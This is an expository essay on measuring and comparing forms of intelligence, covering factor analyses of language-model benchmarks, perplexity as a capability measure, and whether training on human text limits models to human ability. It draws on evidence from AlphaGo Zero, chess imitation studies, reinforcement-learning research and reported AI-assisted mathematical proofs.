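Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon tested Gardner's list in *Beyond g* (2006) by giving 200 adults two tests for each of his eight intelligences. The linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalist and interpersonal tests all had substantial loadings on a general factor. The musical, bodily and self-understanding tests had lower loadings. Gardner's abilities are therefore distinct, but most of the intellectual ones are far from independent.

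Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that many small, independent abilities can produce a general factor, so the factor need not reflect a single thing in the head. If there are 1,000 such abilities and each test draws on a random 500, any two tests will share about 250, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5 even though there is no general ability. The factor also describes how people differ from one another. It gives no information about what all people have in common, or about creatures that nobody tested.

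### The space of possible minds

In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman rejected the idea that a single line divides things with minds from things without. He also rejected the usual alternative, a smooth scale from thermostats up to people, because designs differ in many separate ways and often in discrete steps. Instead of searching for a line, he recommended that researchers survey what different systems, including animals, can and can't do, and work out which designs would make those abilities possible.

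Some abilities, such as echolocation in bats, depend on design. An echo from a moth 1.7 metres away returns in about a hundredth of a second, and the bat adjusts its flight to the delay. Humans can echolocate to a lesser degree, and some blind people learn to find doorways and parked cars by clicking their tongues. Clark's nutcracker, a bird of the North American mountains, buries tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn in thousands of places and finds many of them months later.

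Such comparisons are easy to get wrong. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee, Ayumu, remembered the positions of five numerals, shown for about a fifth of a second, far more accurately than university students did. Two years later Alan Silberberg and David Kearns found that people who practised the task could match him, so the gap was partly due to practice.

### Kelly's argument that "smarter than humans" means nothing

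In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues from this variety that "smarter than humans" has no meaning. He thinks intelligence has many dimensions and each kind of mind is a different mixture of them, so there is no single scale for ranking minds. A squirrel can remember where it put thousands of acorns, and a calculator has long been better than anyone at arithmetic, but neither is smarter than a person in general. Kelly adds that engineering always involves trade-offs, so no mind will be best on every dimension.

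Three numbers per mind are enough to test the argument. Let them stand for calculation, language and spatial skill.

| Mind | Scores | Average, equal weights | Average, language counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 8, 5) | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| B | (9, 4, 6) | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| C | (9, 9, 9) | 9 | 9 |

A and B illustrate Kelly's point. B comes first if all three abilities count equally, A comes first if language counts triple, and nothing in the scores makes one weighting correct. But C comes first on any weighting that gives each ability some value, because it scores at least as high as each of the others on every ability and higher on at least one. Mathematicians say that C dominates A and B. Having several dimensions of intelligence therefore makes some pairs of minds impossible to rank, while others remain easy to rank. A machine that dominated every human being would be smarter than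 humans in a clear sense.

Kelly's argument therefore depends on trade-offs ruling out C. Trade-offs limit what a system can do with a given amount of resources. A's scores add up to 16, B's to 19 and C's to 27, so if each point of ability took a fixed amount of resources, C would only need more resources than A or B. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit in a skull, but a data centre has neither restriction.

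His argument does show that domination is a demanding standard. A machine that beat everyone at science, law and business but couldn't tie a shoelace would not meet it. People who use the word "superintelligence" avoid this problem by counting only intellectual tasks that matter, but someone has to decide which tasks those are.

How often one mind dominates another also depends on whether abilities go together. If two minds have d unrelated abilities and each is equally likely to be ahead on any one of them, the chance that one mind is ahead on all of them is 2 × (1/2)^d. That is one in four with three abilities and one in 512 with ten. If abilities rise and fall together, domination becomes common. Researchers can measure whether they do in AI models.

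### Do abilities rise together in AI models?

Several groups have run factor analysis on language models, treating each model as psychologists treat a person taking a test. In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell, Han Hao and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling) fitted the results better than one, and together they explained most of the variance.

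Larger collections of models gave a stronger general factor. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), David Ilić analysed more than 1,200 models from a public leaderboard and found one factor that explained 85% of the variance, well above the usual human figure. He and Gilles Gignac (2024) then gathered scores for 591 models on 12 tests, chosen to match categories that psychologists use for people. Scores on all the tests were positively correlated, and the analysis found both a general factor and a smaller one that combined knowledge with reading and writing. Models with more weights tended to score higher on both factors, with diminishing returns. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto used a related method and got a similar result, with one component explaining nearly 80% of the variance in standard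 test scores and three explaining about 97%.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in the field, has compared scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems. It found that scores on benchmarks from different fields correlate at about 0.7 across models. It also combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, by assuming that a model of ability C scores

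1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where α describes how sharply that benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The formula lets Epoch compare models that never took the same tests, but it assumes a single dimension and can't show that there is one.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), a separate analysis by Epoch's Greg Burnham, did look for further dimensions. The first component after general ability separated models that were good at long computer tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Anthropic's Claude models were the clearest examples of the first type. Two models of equal general ability can therefore have the same relation as A and B in the table above.

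These findings could instead reflect how language models are developed. Developers train most of them on much the same web text, with much the same methods, and a bigger budget improves all their abilities at once. Among children aged four to fourteen, height correlates strongly with vocabulary because both increase with age, not because they share a general factor. A model's size and date could similarly affect all its test scores. Many models on public leaderboards are also slightly altered copies of a few originals, so 591 models amount to far fewer than 591 independent cases. The studies also left out AlphaFold and Stockfish, which would each score nothing on most of these tests and far above people on one.

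The cause hardly matters for ranking. If a bigger budget raises every score, the newer model still beats the older one on all of them. Prediction does depend on the cause, because a factor that comes from shared training could weaken as soon as companies train for different things, which they can do through reinforcement learning on chosen tasks.

### A profile of ten abilities

In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that researchers measure an AI system's whole profile of abilities. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They based their list of ten abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of human tests. Each ability counts for 10 points. They scored two systems, GPT-4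 (2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025).

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

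GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 because it scores at least as high in every row. The rows also contain more information than the totals. Neither model could store new long-term memories, so without other software to keep notes, neither could learn a colleague's name on Monday and still know it on Friday. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points overall but zero for memory would in effect have amnesia. They also warn that a strength can hide a weakness, as when a model that accepts very long inputs makes up for its lack of memory by rereading everything.

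Adding up the rows lets a high score in mathematics make up for a low score in memory. Fares Fourati objected to this in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) and recalculated the scores with averages that penalise unevenness, which cut GPT-5's score to about 24%.

The method can show how far an AI system falls short of the human profile, but not whether the system exceeds that profile, because ten points is the most it can earn for any ability. GPT-5 can answer questions on more subjects than any adult has studied, and it earns 9 points for that.

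Tests designed for people may also mean something different when a machine takes them. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* (2023) reports that the psychologist Taylor Webb gave GPT-3 abstract puzzles like those in an IQ test, and that it beat a group of undergraduates on some tests of analogy. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that such a result "doesn't mean the same thing that it means for a human". A person who passes the bar exam can very probably also follow a conversation and notice that a contract has a page missing, because these abilities go together in people. Researchers have to check separately whether they do in each kind of machine.

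### Perplexity as a single measure

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for perplexity as a single number that involves no human tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training, and its logarithm is the pretraining loss averaged over the tokens of that text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate".

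Suppose the model gave "really" a probability of 0.1, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.02. The values of −ln p are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91, and their average is 2.30. Perplexity is e raised to this average, which is 10. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Pachocki's figures, in the post from OpenAI, come from a fixed sample of the company's internal code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose.

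| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What it could newly do, on his account |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Reason usefully in written steps |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | below 2.23 | Advanced mathematics and computer security |

He describes a model as a compressor of data, which is equivalent to a predictor. A good code gives shorter labels to more likely tokens, with one bit for a token with probability 1/2, two bits for 1/4, and so on. A million tokens would take up about 178 kilobytes at GPT-3.5's score and 137 at a score of 0.76. Compression is related to intelligence because finding a pattern saves space. A list of prime numbers takes a lot of space to store as digits, but almost none if the system can generate it from the definition of a prime.

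Pachocki mainly argues that perplexity remains a useful measure as models improve. Most of the tests that separated GPT-2 from GPT-3 were too easy by the time of GPT-4, but perplexity has kept falling as new abilities have appeared. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when it moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 and began to get groundbreaking results. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know which ones, and he wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity.

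Perplexity is also more practical than Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which nobody can calculate. Anyone with the model and the text can work out the model's perplexity on that text in an afternoon.

### What perplexity leaves out

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Developers use different training and test data, so their numbers are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. It misses advances made outside pretraining, above all step-by-step reasoning. Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible loss, which must be above zero because some of any text is unpredictable, such as whether a programmer will call a variable "total" or "sum". If the minimum for OpenAI's code were 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.76 would remove a fifth of the avoidable error, while a fall from 0.64 to 0.62 would remove half of what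 remained. He expects small improvements near the minimum to go with large gains in intelligence.

Comparing models is difficult, first because they divide text into tokens differently. Two models might give a 500-byte passage the same total probability, with −ln p equal to 100. If one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.8, although they predicted it equally well. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, therefore suggests that companies may have to report bits per byte, which would be about 0.29 for both models. Microsoft could avoid the problem in one case because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Mowshowitz reports that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

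OpenAI's series may have the same flaw, since the company changed its tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for OpenAI's models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that measurement produced the curve's shape. Mowshowitz, who doubts this, notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. A change of tokens in 2024 could distort the early part of the curve but would not by itself explain a bend in 2026. Pachocki attributes the bend mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power.

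Low perplexity doesn't guarantee correct answers either, a point that Google DeepMind researchers have made, according to the business news site PYMNTS. Suppose two models each answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 every time, so it gets all ten right, with an average loss of 0.51. The second gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 nine times and 0.3 once, so it gets one wrong, but its average loss is only 0.13. The second model has lower perplexity despite being less accurate, because perplexity also depends on how confident a model is in the right answers.

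The most damaging evidence concerns reasoning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-founder, replied to Pachocki in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the figures he used, which are scores from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index.

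| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Score on the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, yet they are 22 points apart on the index. The gap is smaller among Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. Neither model is better on both measures, so Kelly's point holds even for two products of one company.

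Kaplan's figures are also biased, because they come from an index built from benchmarks. Such an index mostly reflects problems with checkable answers, which are the problems that reinforcement learning rewards models for solving. If GPT-4.5 was better at something harder to grade, such as catching the tone of a letter, the index would barely show it.

According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also argues that companies could manipulate the number by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. This matters little while a laboratory uses perplexity to guide its own research, but it matters a great deal once the score has consequences.

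Mowshowitz objects that almost everything about the models improved over these years, so the fact that perplexity fell as mathematics improved doesn't show that one caused the other. Raschka is more favourable, and finds it fascinating how well perplexity still tracks performance as people perceive it. He thinks pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training lets it use that knowledge. On this view, perplexity is a fair measure of the knowledge, which is only one part of a model's ability. It can rank base models from the same company, tested on the same text, but it can't rank forms of intelligence, because a chess engine or a bat has no perplexity.

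### Do different systems come to represent the world alike?

A form of intelligence includes both what a system can do and how it does it. Some researchers think that AI systems are becoming more alike in how they work. Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues named this idea *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), after Plato's view that a single reality lies behind appearances.

A network represents a picture or a sentence as a long list of numbers. Lists from two networks can't be compared entry by entry, because the entries stand for different things, so Huh and colleagues compared which items each network represents similarly. They gave about a thousand pictures to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model. For each captioned picture, they found the ten others with the most similar lists in each model, and counted how many appeared in both sets of ten. If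 the models had nothing in common, about 1% would match by chance. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models more closely, up to about 16%.

Their explanation is that pictures and captions are both effects of the same world. The more tasks a model has to handle, the fewer ways of representing that world will work for all of them. They acknowledge several limits. Sixteen per cent is far from full agreement, and it may or may not grow. Some information can't be put into another form. For example, no description of a total eclipse gives a reader everything a witness saw. Specialised systems may have no reason to converge. And people build AI with human abilities in mind, which could make systems similar for reasons unrelated to the structure of reality.

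Later work supports part of the hypothesis. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha, Collin Zhang and colleagues learned to translate one text model's lists into another's without seeing the same sentence in both. That could hardly work unless the two sets of lists had a similar overall shape, but both models had learned from text. The evidence for similarity between text and image models has weakened. Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić reported in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that larger networks score higher on common measures of similarity because they are larger. After they corrected for this, the apparent convergence in overall structure mostly disappeared, while the agreement about which items are neighbours remained. Even that agreement may be coarse, because the nearest neighbour of a spaniel in a thousand pictures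 is probably another dog, and two models can match on this without matching on finer distinctions.

Martin Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) compared 43 language models with recordings of brain activity from people reading or listening to sentences. They could use the best models' internal numbers to predict nearly all the predictable variation in one set of brain scans, and models that were better at predicting the next word generally matched brain activity better. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same recordings and found that much simpler features, such as the length of a sentence and a word's position in it, explained a large part of that success. In vision, Drew Linsley and colleagues (2023) found that the trend had reversed. As networks became very accurate at classifying photographs, they became worse at predicting activity in a part of the monkey brain that recognises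 objects.

These results suggest that systems which learn about the same world learn some of the same broad categories but differ in much else. Systems that share these categories can still differ in ability. Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2022) examined AlphaZero, which had learned chess without human games, and found that its network represented many ideas from human chess, such as which side has more pieces and whether a king is safe. AlphaZero used these ideas to play better than any person.

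## Whether learning from people limits a machine to human abilities

AlphaZero learned chess from its own games, whereas language models learn mostly from human writing. This difference leads to the most common objection to Step 3, the ceiling argument that a system trained to imitate people can at best equal them. Pretraining teaches a model to predict what a person wrote next. A model that did this perfectly would write just as people do, mistakes included, so its medical advice would be no better than theirs.

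### Predicting a text and writing it

The argument assumes that predicting a text is the same task as writing one. Suppose a student hangs a weight on strings of different lengths, times one full swing for each with a stopwatch, and writes down the results.

| Length of string (metres) | Time of one swing (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 1.42 |
| 1.00 | 2.01 |
| 2.00 | 2.84 |

The student could read 2.84 off the stopwatch without knowing any physics. Someone faking the table could have written 2.6 or 3.1, and few readers would have noticed. But a language model has a low loss only if it gives a high probability to the number that comes next. If it can predict only the rough size and spreads its probability evenly over 100 values, its loss is ln 100, or about 4.6, counting the number as one token. If it has learned that quadrupling the length doubles the time, it can double 1.42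 and narrow the answer to perhaps three values, for a loss of about 1.1.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gives several examples of text that is harder to predict than to write, such as the results sections of scientific papers and news stories about events that nobody foresaw. His clearest example is a list in which each line has the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer only has to multiply the primes, but to predict them from the product, a model has to factor it, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time when the primes are large. He also argues that an actress who can predict exactly which errors you will make isn't necessarily as error-prone as you are.

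Yudkowsky also called it a "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. Some readers objected that this compares a task with a level of performance, since people also face tasks, such as chess, that no person does perfectly. He replied that he meant only that prediction keeps rewarding improvement after a model has reached human ability. This answers the ceiling argument, but it doesn't show that training will take a model past human ability. For example, a model's loss would fall if it could factor the product of two 300-digit primes, but no amount of pretraining is likely to teach it how.

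*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, adds that people are predictors in the same sense, because they learn by predicting what they will sense next. How far the brain works this way is still disputed. But even if it does, it would not follow that people can only predict sensations, and the same inference about language models is equally weak.

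Even if pretraining gives a model abilities beyond those of the writers it learned from, the model won't necessarily use them. When it continues a careless student's essay, it should predict careless mistakes, including ones it could have avoided. Getting the better answer requires something besides pretraining.

### Learning Go without human games

Go is a board game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory. DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned it from records of expert games and then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it defeated Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) suggests that even reliable expert data might limit how well a program can play. To avoid that limit, the team built AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules.

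Its network takes in a position and outputs a probability p for each move and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move, the program uses the network to run 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, and it favours the moves that the simulations tried most often. After the game, a training program adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π × ln p

where z is the actual result, π is a move's share of the simulations, and the sum covers all the moves. (A small extra term keeps the weights from growing too large.) Looking ahead usually produces better moves than the network's first impression, so the network always has a stronger player to learn from. As it catches up, the search that relies on it gets stronger too.

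AlphaGo Zero began by playing at random. After three hours it focused on capturing stones, as human beginners do. After three days and 4.9 million games, it played the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee, under the time limits of that match, and won 100 games to 0.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves of human experts. This network played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. The network trained on human moves remained better at predicting what a professional would play. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer previously unknown variations.

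The AlphaGo that beat Lee learned from human games first, and so did a later version, AlphaGo Master, which won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals. So starting from human examples doesn't keep a program at the human level if enough reinforcement learning follows. The human examples may still have held Master back, since a larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11. Developers of language models also start with human examples and then use reinforcement learning, but they rarely have a task as convenient as Go, where a computer can play millions of games and always determine who won.

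### Strong play from the games of weak players

A model trained to imitate people can sometimes outperform them, even without reinforcement learning. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on games from the chess site Lichess. They limited one model's training games to players rated up to 1000, another's to 1300 and a third's to 1500. The models received each game as a string of characters, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish at three levels of difficulty.

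Such a model's play depends partly on its temperature τ, which users can set after training. The model raises the predicted probability of each move to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1, it plays each move as often as it predicts a person would. As τ approaches 0, it almost always plays the move with the highest predicted probability.

At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays the move it considers most likely, the models trained on chess players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of around 1500. To see how, suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and 10% make each of six different mistakes. A model that imitates them exactly finds the best move 40% of the time, but one that always plays the most likely move finds it every time. Choosing the most likely move works like taking a vote among the players,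 so their individual mistakes cancel out.

Zhang and colleagues proved, under some simplifying assumptions, that a perfect imitator at a temperature (τ) of 1 cannot beat the best of its sources, because its expected score is the average of theirs. The ceiling argument is therefore correct about a model used in this way. Lowering the temperature of the first model raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from about 23% to 30%. Most of the benefit came from relatively few positions, probably those where a weak player is likely to blunder.

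The method fails when people share a mistake. If 60% of players fall into the same trap and 40% find the best move, a model at low temperature falls into the trap every time. Something like this may explain why the third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in that group's moves. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player differs from a 2000-rated player in more than random slips.

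A model can also gain from learning from people who know different things. If two experts each know the answers to questions the other can only guess at, the same procedure yields a model that outperforms both. A language model, for example, has learned from people who know cardiology, tax law or Portuguese grammar, though hardly anyone is an authority on all three.

These results show how a model can outperform each of its teachers, but the standard is modest, since a rating of 1500 is ordinary on Lichess. Zhang and colleagues also say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

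### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

AlphaZero does offer some evidence of that kind. Its network represents many ideas from human chess, and Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas that it had and people lacked. They searched the network's internal numbers for patterns that accompany particular moves. They counted a pattern as new only if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than it fitted human games. The pattern also had to be teachable, so they tested whether a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from a few positions.

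Four leading grandmasters then took a test in three stages. They tried to solve positions that illustrated the new concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions, and then tried to solve fresh ones. All four improved. The study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, had few participants, and it counted AlphaZero's choice of move as the correct answer, so it partly measured how well the players had learned to predict the program. But AlphaZero is much stronger than any of them, so its moves are worth learning to predict. The result suggests that people can learn some of the new ideas a machine discovers without them.

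### What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

Reinforcement learning on a language model starts from a pretrained network, so it might only select among things the network could already do. Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing base models with versions trained further on problems with checkable answers.

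They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. A model with a chance p of success on each attempt has a chance

1 − (1 − p)^k

of solving the problem within k attempts. Suppose a test has two problems, and reinforcement learning makes a model much better at one but destroys its small chance on the other.

| | Chance per attempt, problem A | Chance per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
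|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model does far better than its base model if each gets one attempt, and far worse if each gets 256. Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several families of models and tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The base models were also already reasonably likely to write the solutions that the trained models wrote. They concluded that a trained model's reasoning ability comes from its base model and is limited by it. Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model, did however add new ways of reasoning.

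One objection is that a correct answer may be a lucky guess. In a contest where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 256 random guesses would include the correct answer about 23% of the time. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore required both the reasoning and the answer to be correct, and by that stricter measure the trained models kept their lead on difficult contests. But Yue's group had checked some of the solutions by hand and found sound reasoning among them, so luck can't explain all the correct answers.

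Another possibility is that the training was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. On some puzzles, the starting model failed at every attempt, while the trained model often succeeded. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak. They were smaller in mathematics, where it was already strong, and the results there sometimes resembled those of Yue and colleagues.

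The order of the problems may matter too. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts and training allows a thousand, it has only a 0.1% chance of ever earning a reward, so there is usually nothing to reinforce. Practice on easier problems may raise the chance of success on the hard one to 1 in 100, so that a thousand attempts will almost certainly include some successes. A planned sequence of this kind is called a curriculum, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, against Yue and colleagues, that training on one can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

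Training that only makes existing solutions more likely can still greatly improve what a model can do. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of completing the proof is about 1 in 10^30, so it would never succeed in practice. If training raises its reliability to 99% a step, it succeeds more than a third of the time. AlphaGo Zero is an extreme example. It began by playing random legal moves, so it already had some chance of playing every game it later won, and training still made it better than any human player.

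The evidence from pass@k therefore shows that some reinforcement learning narrows what a model does and can remove a few of its abilities. It doesn't show that models are limited to human abilities. That would require showing that base models have no chance of producing anything people haven't already produced.

### Open problems in mathematics

Problems that nobody has solved are a harder test of the ceiling argument, because the answer isn't in any human text. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which is more than fifty years old. According to the conjecture, in any network of points and lines that stays connected if any one line is removed, one can choose closed loops that together cover every line exactly twice, as the outlines of a cube's six faces cover each of its edges. In *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math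 conjecture*, Howlett (2026) quotes the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon, who found the proof surprisingly short.

A much more famous result followed in November. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the zeta function is zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers with real part 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes below any limit stays close to a known estimate. For primes below a million, his conjecture implies that the estimate is off by at most about 550. It is actually about 130 too high.

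On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that specialists had examined. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement, which rules out the possibility that a term had been redefined to make the theorem trivial. Several separately written programs then checked the proof itself. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of these programs have been formally proved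 never to accept an incorrect proof.

This is very strong evidence that the proof is correct, and it doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic. The certificate covers the original hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a proof of the generalised version, which applies to a wider family of functions and which the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating calls "vastly more important".

Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes how Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. The result is therefore evidence about what an expert and a model can do together. But it is hard to describe it as mere imitation, because Claude supplied key steps in parts of the argument where Alpöge admits he isn't yet expert.

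Outsiders have checked some other results only in part. OpenAI announced in October that an unreleased model had solved the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, which is to find a rigorous mathematical foundation for the equations physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five outside physicists confirmed on 10 November that the Lean version corresponds to the problem. OpenAI had convened the group and had not released the model's 1,147-page written proof, which the physicists do not claim to understand fully.

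The Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for flowing liquids and gases, is less settled. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, reports that OpenAI claimed a solution in September. Its agents had reached it in 88 hours, though they built on earlier human research. One mathematician compared the feat to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, according to Howlett in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. But Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen later showed that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. A successful check of the Lean proof therefore doesn't show that the written proof is correct. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a separate claim in November, but it depends on a numerical certificate that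 they had not yet released.

In October OpenAI also published 377 results. Torres reports that most of them came from a single prompt. They would be better evidence than the Riemann proof of what a model can do without expert guidance, but they have had less scrutiny. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the Riemann proof, noted in November that nobody had yet run the full set of Lean checks on many of them.

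A defender of the ceiling argument could reply that the models only recombined human ideas, and there is some support for this. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. Keating told the Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, that OpenAI's proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis uses many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. But he thinks the proof of the full hypothesis has "completely different ingredients". James Maynard, also at Oxford, says it is too early to tell how much of it is conceptually new, and Buzzard says the proof is correct but "we just don't know what the proof is".

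Even if every idea in the proof turns out to have come from people, the reply concedes the main point, because mathematicians had the same literature and, in Riemann's case, 167 years. Combining known ideas in a way nobody else has managed is a large part of what people admire in a great mathematician. The number theorist Frank Calegari, defending Alpöge, borrowed the image of a library that contains every possible book, in which Alpöge had found the volume with the proof and taken it off the shelf. If Yue and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning also finds books that are already in the library, which is the whole difficulty when the library is that large.

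It is still an open question whether AI can also build theories, the concepts that explain why a theorem is true. Many researchers had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to need a new theory.

### Errors that models learn from people

Models that succeed in mathematics can still repeat human mistakes in other subjects. Where many people share a false belief, a model that predicts human writing better may repeat it more reliably. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans asked language models 817 questions that people often get wrong, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Many people expect arthritis, but nothing in particular happens. The best model answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, probably because they had learned more accurately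 what people tend to write.

Later models score much higher on this test. But the questions have been public for years, and developers can train models to reject well-known myths, so the higher scores are only weak evidence that the models avoid misconceptions nobody has thought to test.

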